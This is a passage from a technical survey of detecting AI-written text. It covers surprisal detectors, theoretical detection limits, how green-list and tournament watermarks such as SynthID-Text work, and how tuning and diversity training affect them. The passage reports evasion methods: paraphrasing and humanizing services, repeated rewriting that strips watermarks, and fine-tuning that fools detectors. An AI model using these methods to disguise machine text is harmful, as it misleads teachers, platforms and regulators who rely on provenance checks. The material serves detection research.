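| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 547 | 4,374 |

The text was more predictable and repetitive than human writing at low temperatures, and mostly nonsense at the highest ones. An AUROC of 0.01 is therefore another reversal, with machine text far more surprising than human writing. A human reader would notice the difference at once, and so would a detector that flagged extreme surprisal.

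Dugan and colleagues worry about the repetition penalty partly because, according to the paper that introduced it, penalised text often sounds more human. The perplexities in the table make that doubtful for Llama-3.2-3B, whose penalised text was much further from human writing than its ordinary samples. But the perplexities need some caution, because they are averages that a few extreme texts can distort, and they jump erratically between some neighbouring settings.

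Dubois and colleagues name the generator but don't say it was instruction-tuned, so it was probably the base model. The same temperature should affect a tuned model less because its probabilities are already more concentrated. If a tuned model gives one candidate word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a temperature of 1.2 lowers the first only to about 0.98.

Detectors that measure how surprisal varies through a text may lose accuracy more slowly than those that average it. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) finds that, across several sampling methods, all the scores it tests got worse as sampling became broader, but log-likelihood did so faster than scores based on fluctuation. Above a temperature of 1.2, surprisal could even fluctuate more in machine text than in human text, reversing the usual difference. Basani and Chen similarly argue that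 DivEye holds up better under paraphrasing because the pattern of surprisal across a whole text survives changes to individual words.

### The cost in meaning and fluency

Broader sampling mainly makes the text less fluent. It can also introduce factual errors, since the software applies the same temperature to a date or a surname, where only one token is right, as to an adjective, where many would do. Paraphrased text usually stays readable because a competent model has written it, but its meaning can change.

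Krishna and colleagues used sentence embeddings to score how close their paraphrases were in meaning to the original text. Between 88% and 99% of the paraphrases scored above the average for paraphrases by human translators. Sadasivan and colleagues asked people to rate passages that a model had paraphrased up to five times in a row. With one paraphraser, raters gave one of the top two marks to 70% of the passages for keeping the content and to 89% for grammar and quality. With another, the figures were 83% and 88%.

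Similarity scores can miss small but important changes, such as one wrong number in an otherwise faithful article, so Wang and colleagues checked individual facts. They took the public outputs of 11 commercial services that rewrite machine text to look human, and compared the numbers, names and quoted phrases with those in the originals. Each service changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Much of this was rewording of quoted phrases, many of which were sample sentences rather than anyone's actual words. For names and numbers alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

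Each service had only 20 such documents, so the individual rates are rough. The open rewriting model that Wang and colleagues ran on federal texts was more accurate, keeping at least 97% of numbers and names. Most of the quotations in those texts were real statements by named people, and the model reworded at least 12 of 18 despite an instruction to leave quotations unchanged.

Across the 11 services, those that evaded detectors better tended to preserve facts less well. The correlation was −0.46, but its uncertainty range, −0.65 to 0.08, includes zero. The two services that detectors caught most often still altered facts in about half of the documents.

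### How much evidence can be left?

A detector might fail because it measures the wrong thing or because the text no longer contains enough evidence. For the second case, Sadasivan and colleagues give a limit on detection that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person writes the text and the probability that the model does. It is 0 if these probabilities are equal for every text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

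At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. On a plot of one against the other, the detector's curve must therefore stay on or below a line that starts at height TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. That line cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV off a square of area 1. The remaining area is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which gives the bound:

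AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible error rate, half the texts being human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

The last column is (1 − TV)/2, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives for an ideal detector that knows both sets of probabilities exactly. In the four-option example, where the base model stands in for human writers, raising the tuned model's temperature to 1.5 lowers TV from 0.33 to 0.19 and the maximum AUROC for a single word from 0.77 to 0.67.

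Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models become better at imitating people. Their bound describes what happens if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text falls, but it doesn't establish that TV will fall. Nobody can measure TV directly for whole texts because there are too many possible texts. Alignment tuning also aims at answers that raters prefer, which can take a model further from human writing even as its abilities improve. Schnell adds that human writing has no single set of probabilities. A schoolchild's essays and a lawyer's contracts could be at very different distances from the same model's output.

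Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that even a small total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is enough for detection if the detector has more text. They consider n independent texts from the same source, such as the posts of one social media account. The TV between a collection of n human texts and one of n machine texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so if TV falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the detector needs about 25 times as many texts.

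Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, and TV is 0.1. Scoring one text gives an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Averaging the scores of 25 independent texts raises the AUROC to 0.81, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96.

Some of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments support the argument. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still improved as the texts got longer.

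The researchers also estimated, less convincingly, that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. They used about 500 passages of each kind, and most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of that size, so even two sets of human passages would seem to have almost nothing in common.

As Schnell points out, the two papers don't contradict each other. One describes what happens when the distance shrinks, and the other explains how to use the distance that remains. In practice, it is difficult to get independent texts. A second paragraph of the same essay shares its subject, prompt and style with the first, so it adds less evidence than a separate text would. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent texts, in which detection requires more texts. Schnell notes that reading more text can't make an ideal detector worse,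 but without further assumptions its error rate need not approach zero. A platform investigating an account with thousands of posts is in a much better position than a teacher with one essay.

### Searching the provider's records

A search of stored outputs avoids the bound because it uses information from outside the text. It checks whether a particular model wrote something very similar, rather than whether a model could have written something like this. Krishna and colleagues proposed this as a defence against paraphrasing, which changes the words but is supposed to keep the content.

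One test used a search that compares a text with stored machine-written passages and flags it if the closest match is similar enough. With 15 million passages stored and a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases of book-style passages and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style passages. Matching by shared words worked better than matching by meaning with embeddings, so the paraphrases must have kept many of the original words. The search did worse on short texts, detecting less than 25% of 20-word excerpts.

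A popular service might produce 15 million answers within days, and the chance of an accidental match grows as more answers are stored. On the Wikipedia passages, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4% when the store grew from one million texts to 15 million. Storage is cheap, and Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about five terabytes a month.

Privacy is harder to solve. Even if the search returns only a yes or no, anyone who can query it could test guesses about what other users received from the model. The store would also include essays that people wrote themselves and asked the model to polish, and a search would match those as readily as essays the model wrote. People who run an open model on their own computers leave no record with any provider.

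Paraphrasing a text several times also weakens the search. Sadasivan and colleagues used this method to lower the search's detection rate from 100% to below 60%, and it removes much of a watermark too. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives two possible explanations for such a failure. The search may have missed a faithful paraphrase, or the text may no longer have meant the same thing.

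## How does tuning affect watermarks?

Watermarking software uses a secret key to influence some of a model's choices between tokens. This works only where more than one token is reasonably likely. Tuning usually leaves fewer such places, so it tends to weaken a watermark, although the same narrowing helps surprisal-based detectors.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model chooses each token, the software does the following:

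1. It combines the preceding token or tokens with the secret key and turns the result into a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities as usual and draws a token.

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists from the text and the key, counts the green tokens, G, among the N tokens of the text, and computes

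z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

Someone who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ, so z measures how many standard deviations the green count is above the expected count. A threshold of 4 wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. Plain or formulaic writing doesn't raise this false-positive rate, because a common word is as likely to be red as a rare one. Repetition can raise it, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, but the detector can avoid this by counting each pair only once.

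In a 200-token text with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the watermark adds 2 to each green token's score, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e², or about 7.4. If half the probability is on green tokens at every step, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The text then has about 176 green tokens, 76 more than expected without the watermark, so z is 76/√50 ≈ 10.8.

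Now suppose one token has a probability of 99% at every step. It is green half the time, and the model nearly always picks it whatever its colour. The watermark has the most effect if the remaining 1% is always the opposite colour. Even then, when the likely token is red, δ raises the chance of a green one only from 1% to about 7%, so about 53% of the tokens are green and z is about 1. If the remaining 1% is spread over many tokens of both colours, the green share is about 52% and z is about 0.5.

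Watermarks become easier to detect in longer texts, but the improvement is slow. With the half-and-half choices, the average z reaches 4 after 28 tokens. When one token has 99% probability, reaching 4 takes about 3,450 tokens in the favourable case and 13,000 in the unfavourable one.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure openness with spike entropy. For these settings, it is the sum of p/(1 + 0.76p) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability. They prove that the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. This lower bound is 50% if one token is certain and approaches 88% if the probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

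In the main experiment, OPT-1.3B, a small base model, continued news articles for 200 tokens. The average spike entropy was 0.807, which guarantees an average of about 142 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts at a z-score threshold of 4. All the misses came from the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, where the model had the least choice of tokens. One miss was a near-copy of a real news story, with a z-score of −1.1. Memorised text therefore causes opposite errors in the two kinds of detector. Binoculars flagged the US Constitution as machine-written, while a watermark detector can miss a memorised passage that a watermarked model produced.

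### Tournament sampling

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can harm the writing if δ is large. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, can avoid this on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to make a random-looking seed.
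2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. Three rounds need eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores. The last token left becomes the next token of the text.

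After "The soup was", the eight candidates might be "hot" four times, "good" twice, and "thick" and "cold" once each. Suppose the first-round pairs are hot–good, hot–hot, good–thick and hot–cold, and that "good" and "thick" score 1 while "hot" and "cold" score 0. "Good" beats "hot", and "hot" wins against itself. The other two matches are ties, which "thick" and "hot" win by coin toss. In the second round, "hot" and "thick" score 1 and "good" scores 0, so "hot" beats "good", while "thick" ties with the other "hot" and wins the toss. If "thick" scores 1 and "hot" scores 0 in the final, the model writes "thick".

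To detect the watermark, the software averages the text's token scores over all rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because high-scoring tokens tend to win.

The tournament leaves the average probabilities unchanged because the scores don't favour any token in advance. When two different tokens are paired, each is equally likely to win across all possible seeds. This is like drawing two tokens from the model and tossing a coin to keep one, which gives the same probabilities as drawing a single token. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

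The tournament does not preserve the model's word probabilities on average if three candidates compete in each match. Suppose two are "hot" and one is "cold", so a random pick would choose "cold" a third of the time. In the tournament, "cold" outscores "hot" a quarter of the time. They tie half the time, and "cold" then has a one-in-three chance of winning. In total, "cold" wins 5/12 of the matches, which makes rarer words appear too often. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches for users who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

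The version with two competitors seems to have no noticeable effect on quality. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points. It does reduce variety between answers, though, because token probabilities are unchanged only when averaged over many seeds. With a fixed key, the same four tokens always produce the same seed, so answers to one prompt lean towards the same winning tokens wherever their wording matches.

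Tournament sampling depends on having several plausible next tokens as much as the green list does. If both candidates in a match are the same token, the match adds no evidence, and the winner's score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner has the higher of two random scores, which averages 0.75. The average score from the first round is therefore 0.5 plus a quarter of the chance that two draws differ. In the earlier four-option example, that chance was 70% for the base model and 43% after tuning, so the average falls from 0.675 to about 0.61. When one token has a 99% probability, the chance is about 2% and the average is about 0.505.

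More rounds add evidence, but each one uses up some of the remaining entropy. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) measured entropy in layered watermarks on a tuned Llama model and found that it fell at every layer. A weaker mark in each layer left more entropy for the later ones.

### Measurements on base and tuned models

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, come closest to a direct comparison. They define a text's watermark potential as 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, so it is zero if the model had no choice. They measured it on 200 prompts per model:

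| Model | Type | Prompts | Watermark potential per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | Base | News articles to continue | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | Base | News articles to continue | 0.59 |
| Alpaca-7B | LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning | User instructions | 0.28 |

Only about a quarter of Alpaca's watermarked responses were detectable at a significance level of 1%, although they were typically longer than the base models' texts. Detection became reliable once a response's total potential exceeded about 60. Reaching that total takes about 100 tokens at LLaMA's average rate and about 215 at Alpaca's, which is more than the experiment's 200-token limit.

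The prompts differ as well as the models, so tuning may not account for the whole drop. News articles allow a wider range of text than many instructions do. But Yang and colleagues found lower token entropy in tuned models on the same tasks, so tuning probably caused much of the drop.

On Alpaca, a green-list watermark with δ = 2 did noticeably better than watermarks that leave the average probabilities unchanged. Its advantage came from changing the probabilities, which produced text with more watermark potential (less predictable tokens) than Alpaca's ordinary responses. A watermark that preserves the average probabilities can't increase the potential this way, and it can't work at all on a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt.

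Tuned models also differ in how detectable watermarks are in their text. *WaterMax* (2024) reports that watermarks were very hard to detect in text from Llama-2-7b-chat, which had low entropy. Text from Llama-3-8b-Instruct had more entropy for a watermark to use, and text from Phi-3-mini had the most. Llama-2-7b-chat also belongs to the model pair that worked best for measuring the alignment imprint. Strong tuning may explain both why it is a good reference for detecting other assistants' text and why watermarks in its own text are hard to detect.

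Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, tested watermarks against ordinary detectors on the same tuned model, Gemma-7B-instruct. The human texts were answers to the same prompts, and each detector saw 100 tokens. These are the percentages of texts classified correctly, with human and machine texts in equal numbers:

| Watermark | Watermark alone | Binoculars alone | RoBERTa classifier alone | Watermark and RoBERTa combined |
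| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 85.9 | 96.2 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 85.1 | 96.7 |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 82.2 | 98.2 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 90.4 | 93.1 | 86.0 | 98.3 |

Scott Aaronson's scheme, like SynthID-Text, changes only the source of randomness. In every row, Binoculars outperformed the watermark detector, even though only the watermark detector had the key. Plain likelihood under Gemma itself, at 91.7%, was also more accurate than Aaronson's watermark. When a tuned model writes a short text, the traces of tuning can therefore be better evidence than a watermark.

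Combining a watermark with a classifier worked best because the two tend to fail on different texts. The RoBERTa classifier was about equally accurate whether the prompt allowed many possible responses or few. The table also shows that strengthening the watermark by raising δ moved the text further from Gemma's usual wording, and both Binoculars and RoBERTa became slightly less accurate.

### Code, facts and proofreading

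The task can restrict a model's choices as much as tuning does. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) report that on routine tasks, Llama and Mistral models gave one token a probability of at least 50% in more than 90% of their choices. For watermarks that score each token 0 or 1 and leave the average token probabilities unchanged, they prove that the evidence guaranteed per token is proportional to 1 minus the top token's probability. Raising that probability from 50% to 99% therefore cuts the guaranteed evidence by a factor of 50.

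Bahri and Wieting sorted their prompts by the entropy of Gemma's responses. Watermark detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the lowest-entropy fifth of prompts than on the highest. Adding a RoBERTa classifier raised accuracy on the lowest fifth from 75% to over 95%.

Code is hard to watermark because the preceding tokens determine so many of the next ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up the numbers in a list, which a programmer and a model would write identically. A watermark that forced a different token could break the program.

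One remedy is for the detector to ignore tokens where the model had no choice. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, of which 150 are forced and 50 are open. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, about half the forced tokens and 88% of the open ones are green, or 119 in all. That gives a z of 2.7, below the threshold of 4. If the detector counts only the 50 open tokens, 44 are green and z rises to 5.4, because the forced tokens no longer dilute the evidence from the open ones.

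*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) watermarks only positions with enough entropy. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) keeps all the tokens but gives more weight to those with high entropy. Both methods need an estimate of entropy to check a text. This can require running a language model, which removes one of the watermark's practical advantages. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) reduces the computation by using a network of 130 million parameters to predict which positions have high entropy.

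*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) added watermarks to passages by Charles Dickens by having a model rephrase them. Ignoring low-entropy tokens helped in only some configurations, and never by more than 20%. Larger models rephrased better at a given watermark strength, but only small ones could reach the highest strengths. Dathathri and colleagues similarly say that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so watermarks may get harder to embed as models improve, even if tuning doesn't change.

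### Watermarks in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Google was the first of the three companies to use a text watermark at scale. After the test on 20 million responses, it put the quality-preserving version of SynthID-Text into Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues reported in October 2024 that this version was marking the chatbot's responses.

Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains its limits in terms of how many words Claude gets to choose:

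- On short passages, there are too few choices for a confident result.
- On factual passages, many words have only one right answer. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica".
- In code, the watermark mostly has to rely on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments.
- In proofreading, it can affect only the corrections, because the person chose all the other words.

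The company says it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required. Tournament sampling would have that effect without any special rule, because if all eight candidates are "Mathematica", the tournament can only select "Mathematica".

A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up, translate or format their own drafts could produce marked documents. This is a real possibility for translation but much less likely for light tidying. A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text, not necessarily that Claude wrote it.

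Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Bahri and Wieting's results suggest that even an ordinary paraphrase can be enough. After another assistant rewrote Gemma's watermarked responses, the watermark detectors they tested did little better than guessing, while most of the other detectors were still about 70–80% accurate. Bahri and Wieting did not test SynthID-Text itself.

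The watermark now covers many models that Anthropic released before August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose output may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default sampling settings, but does not explain why. Low entropy seems an unlikely cause, because the warning also covers settings that would make the model's choices less predictable. The cause is more likely to be how the software applies the watermark on those models. Only eligible organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, can use the detector.

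OpenAI followed in October 2026 with a watermark called textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it applies to eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the EU, and that developers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and gives researchers first access to its detector. As with Claude, edits and short texts make the mark harder to find, according to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026). OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Even if it does, a watermark can only use the choices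 the model leaves open.

### What higher entropy would do

If a model's next-token choices became less predictable, its watermark would get stronger even if surprisal-based detectors got worse. The table below shows both effects in the four-option example. Each green list contains two of the four options (γ = 0.5), δ is 2, and the text consists of 200 such choices. The surprisal figures are for unmarked text.

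| Model | Token entropy | Surprisal under the base model | Green tokens | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits | 87% | 10.4 |
| Tuned, raters prefer likely text | 1.14 | 1.50 | 78% | 7.9 |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 1.53 | 1.65 | 83% | 9.4 |
| Tuned, raters strongly prefer unlikely text | 1.21 | 2.96 | 79% | 8.2 |

Raising the temperature of the model that favours likely text increases the watermark's z-score from 7.9 to 9.4, although it weakens the signal for detectors that look for low surprisal.

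In the last row, the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, but those tokens are unlikely under the base model. Its watermark is nearly as weak as the one in the second row, and its text has high surprisal, so a detector that flags predictable text would miss it. Watermark strength depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which tokens are likely, but surprisal also depends on how likely those tokens are under the base model. Tuning can therefore weaken watermarking and surprisal-based detection at the same time.

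To help a watermark, the extra variety also has to come from many points in the text where several words are plausible. A model that picked one of a hundred plots in its first few words and then wrote each story predictably would give widely different answers but leave little room for a watermark. There would be far more room if the model told much the same story each time in freely varying words.

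Bahri and Wieting's data seem to complicate the contrast, because likelihood-based detection also improved on prompts with higher entropy. In the comparison they plot, however, the detector had to distinguish the model's text from that of another assistant, Mistral-7B-instruct. Detection may have improved because the two assistants' answers differ more on open prompts. A proper test would raise the entropy of a single model, keep the prompts the same, and measure how well both kinds of detector distinguish its answers from human ones.

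## Would training for diversity make text harder to detect?

Several training methods can restore some of the variety a model loses in tuning. Their developers measured that variety but didn't run a detector on the text, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Any prediction therefore depends on which kind of variety a method restores. A model can give twenty different answers in one recognisable style, and a detector given only one of them may classify it as easily as before.

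A rough calculation shows that a model's answers can become much more varied while its wording stays almost as predictable. Suppose a model that always used the same plot learns to choose evenly among 1,000 plots, but tells each one as predictably as before. The choice adds log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of entropy to the story, or 0.02 bits per token over 500 tokens. Yang and colleagues found that tuned models often had 1 to 2.3 bits per token less entropy than their base models, so the added variety would restore only 1–2% of the lost entropy.

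### Rewarding answers that are both rare and good

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change which answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, chooses each pair differently:

1. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers with scores close to the highest go into one pool, and answers with scores close to the lowest go into another. A setting, ρ, determines how close they have to be, as a percentage of the range of scores.
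3. The rarest answer in the good pool becomes the preferred answer.
4. The most common answer in the bad pool becomes the rejected one.

Training then uses the normal DPO loss, in which y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π₀ the starting model and σ the logistic function:

−log σ(β log [π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)])

The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely than under the starting model. Training on ordinary pairs concentrates probability on the top-scoring answers, while training on DivPO's pairs also spreads probability among answers that are nearly as good.

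The researchers tried three definitions of rarity, based on word counts, a language model's judgment, and the answer's probability under the model. Under the last definition, the preferred answer is the least probable good answer, which directly counters the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before the extra training, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. The table gives the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three:

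| Model | Distinct values | Valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| The same, after DPO | 8.5% | 100% |
| The same, after DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The gain over the original Llama is probably larger than it looks. Each model wrote 10,000 answers, but fewer than half of Llama's were valid, and a smaller set tends to contain fewer repeats.

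In the second experiment, models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had a model write a paragraph-long story from each list. A set of stories contained 708 distinct words when written from DPO's lists and 814 when written from DivPO's.

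However, the diversity-trained model supplied only the five words. The ordinary Llama assistant wrote every story, so the stories vary even though the writer stayed the same. A detector that catches Llama's ordinary stories should catch most of these too. DivPO might widen the choice of words if developers used it on long prose, especially with the surprisal criterion, but these experiments used it to train models only on short outputs.

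*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (July 2026) targets wording more directly by applying DPO to sets of answers. The preferred set contains several answers with the same meaning in different words, and the rejected set contains near-repeats. This training could widen the range of likely words throughout an answer, which would affect surprisal detectors and watermarks. But it teaches the model to vary its wording across a list of answers to one question, and that might not carry over to a single essay.

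### Giving entropy its own weight

The KL penalty normally gives entropy and closeness to the reference model the same weight, β. If entropy has a separate weight, α, the objective becomes

Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

and the best tuned model is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the usual solution. When α is twice β, each answer's probability is proportional to the square root of its usual value, exactly as if the software sampled whole answers at a temperature of 2. In the four-option example, this undoes much of the narrowing:

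| Model | A, B, C, D | Entropy | Surprisal under the base model | Imprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits | −0.44 bits |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.73, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.14 | 1.50 | +0.36 |
| Tuning with α = 2β | 0.51, 0.27, 0.13, 0.09 | 1.71 | 1.75 | −0.18 |

The imprint here compares the ordinary tuned model with the base model, as a detector with a fixed pair of models would. If the options were single tokens, both the surprisal signal and the imprint would shrink by about two-thirds or more.

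Real answers have hundreds of tokens, and the objective rewards only their total entropy. A model could get the full reward by raising entropy only in its opening sentence, which would do little to make the text harder to detect.

The direction of the KL penalty also affects diversity. The usual penalty averages over the tuned model's own answers, so it barely penalises the model for no longer giving an answer that the base model would have given. The opposite version averages over the base model's answers and penalises this heavily. Lanchantin and colleagues cite experiments in which the opposite version preserved the most diversity and the usual one gave the best accuracy.

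A cruder method rewards entropy at every token. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, trained four small models from scratch, each with 410 million parameters, and subtracted λ times the entropy from the ordinary prediction loss:

| λ | Perplexity | Share of distinct four-token sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 239 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 787 | 0.80 |

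Mahapatra considers the last model the best overall, but its perplexity suggests otherwise. Random words would score close to 1 on the diversity measure. Like a high temperature, the entropy reward applies even where only one token is right. If a position has two possible tokens and one is right 99% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of about 98% with λ at 0.1, 77% with λ at 1, and 58% with λ at 5.

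Too much entropy also makes text easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues found that very diverse samples contained grammatical errors and even switched languages, while samples within the human range of word variety were fluent. To look human, a model would have to match how much people vary at each point in a text, but an entropy bonus doesn't teach it where they vary.

### Training on many valid answers

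Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, try to teach that difference with data. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting a particular person's opinions, writing poems in a given form or drawing numbers from a distribution. Each training example describes a task and lists several valid outputs in random order. Training makes one pass over the data and computes the loss only on the outputs.

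Training on the first output teaches the model variety between answers. Only the description is available at that point, so the model gets the lowest average loss by giving every valid output its proper share of probability. Training on the later outputs teaches something closer to range of style. If the earlier outputs all came from one person, the model can lower its loss by inferring what that person is like. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs alone.

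The researchers applied this to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the results with each family's base model and official assistant. To measure variety, they generated 100 answers to each of 22 tasks and counted the distinct valid ones. These are averages over the three families:

| Model | Distinct valid answers, from a description | The same, with three examples added | Divergence from target distributions | Loss on free text, relative to Spectrum Tuning |
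| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 | 1.00 |
| Official assistant | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 | 1.30 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The base models seldom produce a valid answer without examples, though they can produce many different ones, and the official assistants keep repeating the same valid answers. Spectrum Tuning largely avoids both problems. It also works when it starts from the assistants' weights instead of the base models', giving an average of 33.4 distinct valid answers.

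The last column of the table is the most relevant to detection. The entropy of the texts is the same whichever model predicts them, so a higher loss means that the model diverges more from the process that wrote them. On questions that people typed to chatbots, the loss was 69 for Gemma's base model, 70 after Spectrum Tuning and 117 for the official assistant. The Spectrum-tuned model kept nearly all of the base model's ability to predict human wording.

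This suggests that Spectrum-tuned text might look about as human to a detector as base-model text does. But low loss only means that the model gives human text a reasonable probability. The model could also write things people wouldn't, and a detector could look for those.

Spectrum-tuned models also aren't full assistants. On standard tests of ability, they did about as well as base models and generally worse than official assistants. In a human evaluation of open-ended chat prompts, Spectrum Tuning increased the number of distinct valid answers Gemma gave on one set of 100 prompts, but did no better than the base model given examples on another. Many prompts in the second set had requirements such as "in five words", which the Spectrum-tuned model often failed to meet. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving the best single chat answer may partly conflict with producing a faithful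 spread of answers.

### The nearest evidence from detectors

The closest thing to a direct test is a control experiment by Xu and colleagues. They further trained the tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on ordinary web text, using the plain next-token objective and no detector, then had them continue the same openings as before. GPTZero and Pangram rated the new continuations as much more likely to be human, which closed a large part of the gap between the tuned and base models. The result held for both model families and for both human and machine-written openings.

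This probably happened because the models became more like base models again. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the entropy or diversity of the text, so we can't tell whether the detectors responded to greater variety or to the loss of an assistant's style. They also didn't test how well the models still followed instructions, and they cite earlier work in which further training on raw text damaged that ability. If the models' text looked human because they had stopped behaving like assistants, the result is weak evidence about whether a good assistant could write text that looks human.

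Two related experiments suggest that training has to change the model's deeper layers to have much effect. The models in these experiments were trained to reword text, so the results don't directly test training on web text. When the researchers trained only the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token scores, the effect was much weaker. Llama's text looked more human only when it lost much of its meaning, and Qwen's still looked far less human than after normal training. A detectable style is therefore probably more than a short list of overused words that a model could learn to avoid.

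In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The text kept its meaning, but both detectors still gave it a low probability of being human. The researchers suspect, but couldn't check, that OpenAI mixes in further tuning of its own. If so, a provider's training can preserve the traces that detectors pick up, even when customers alter the model.

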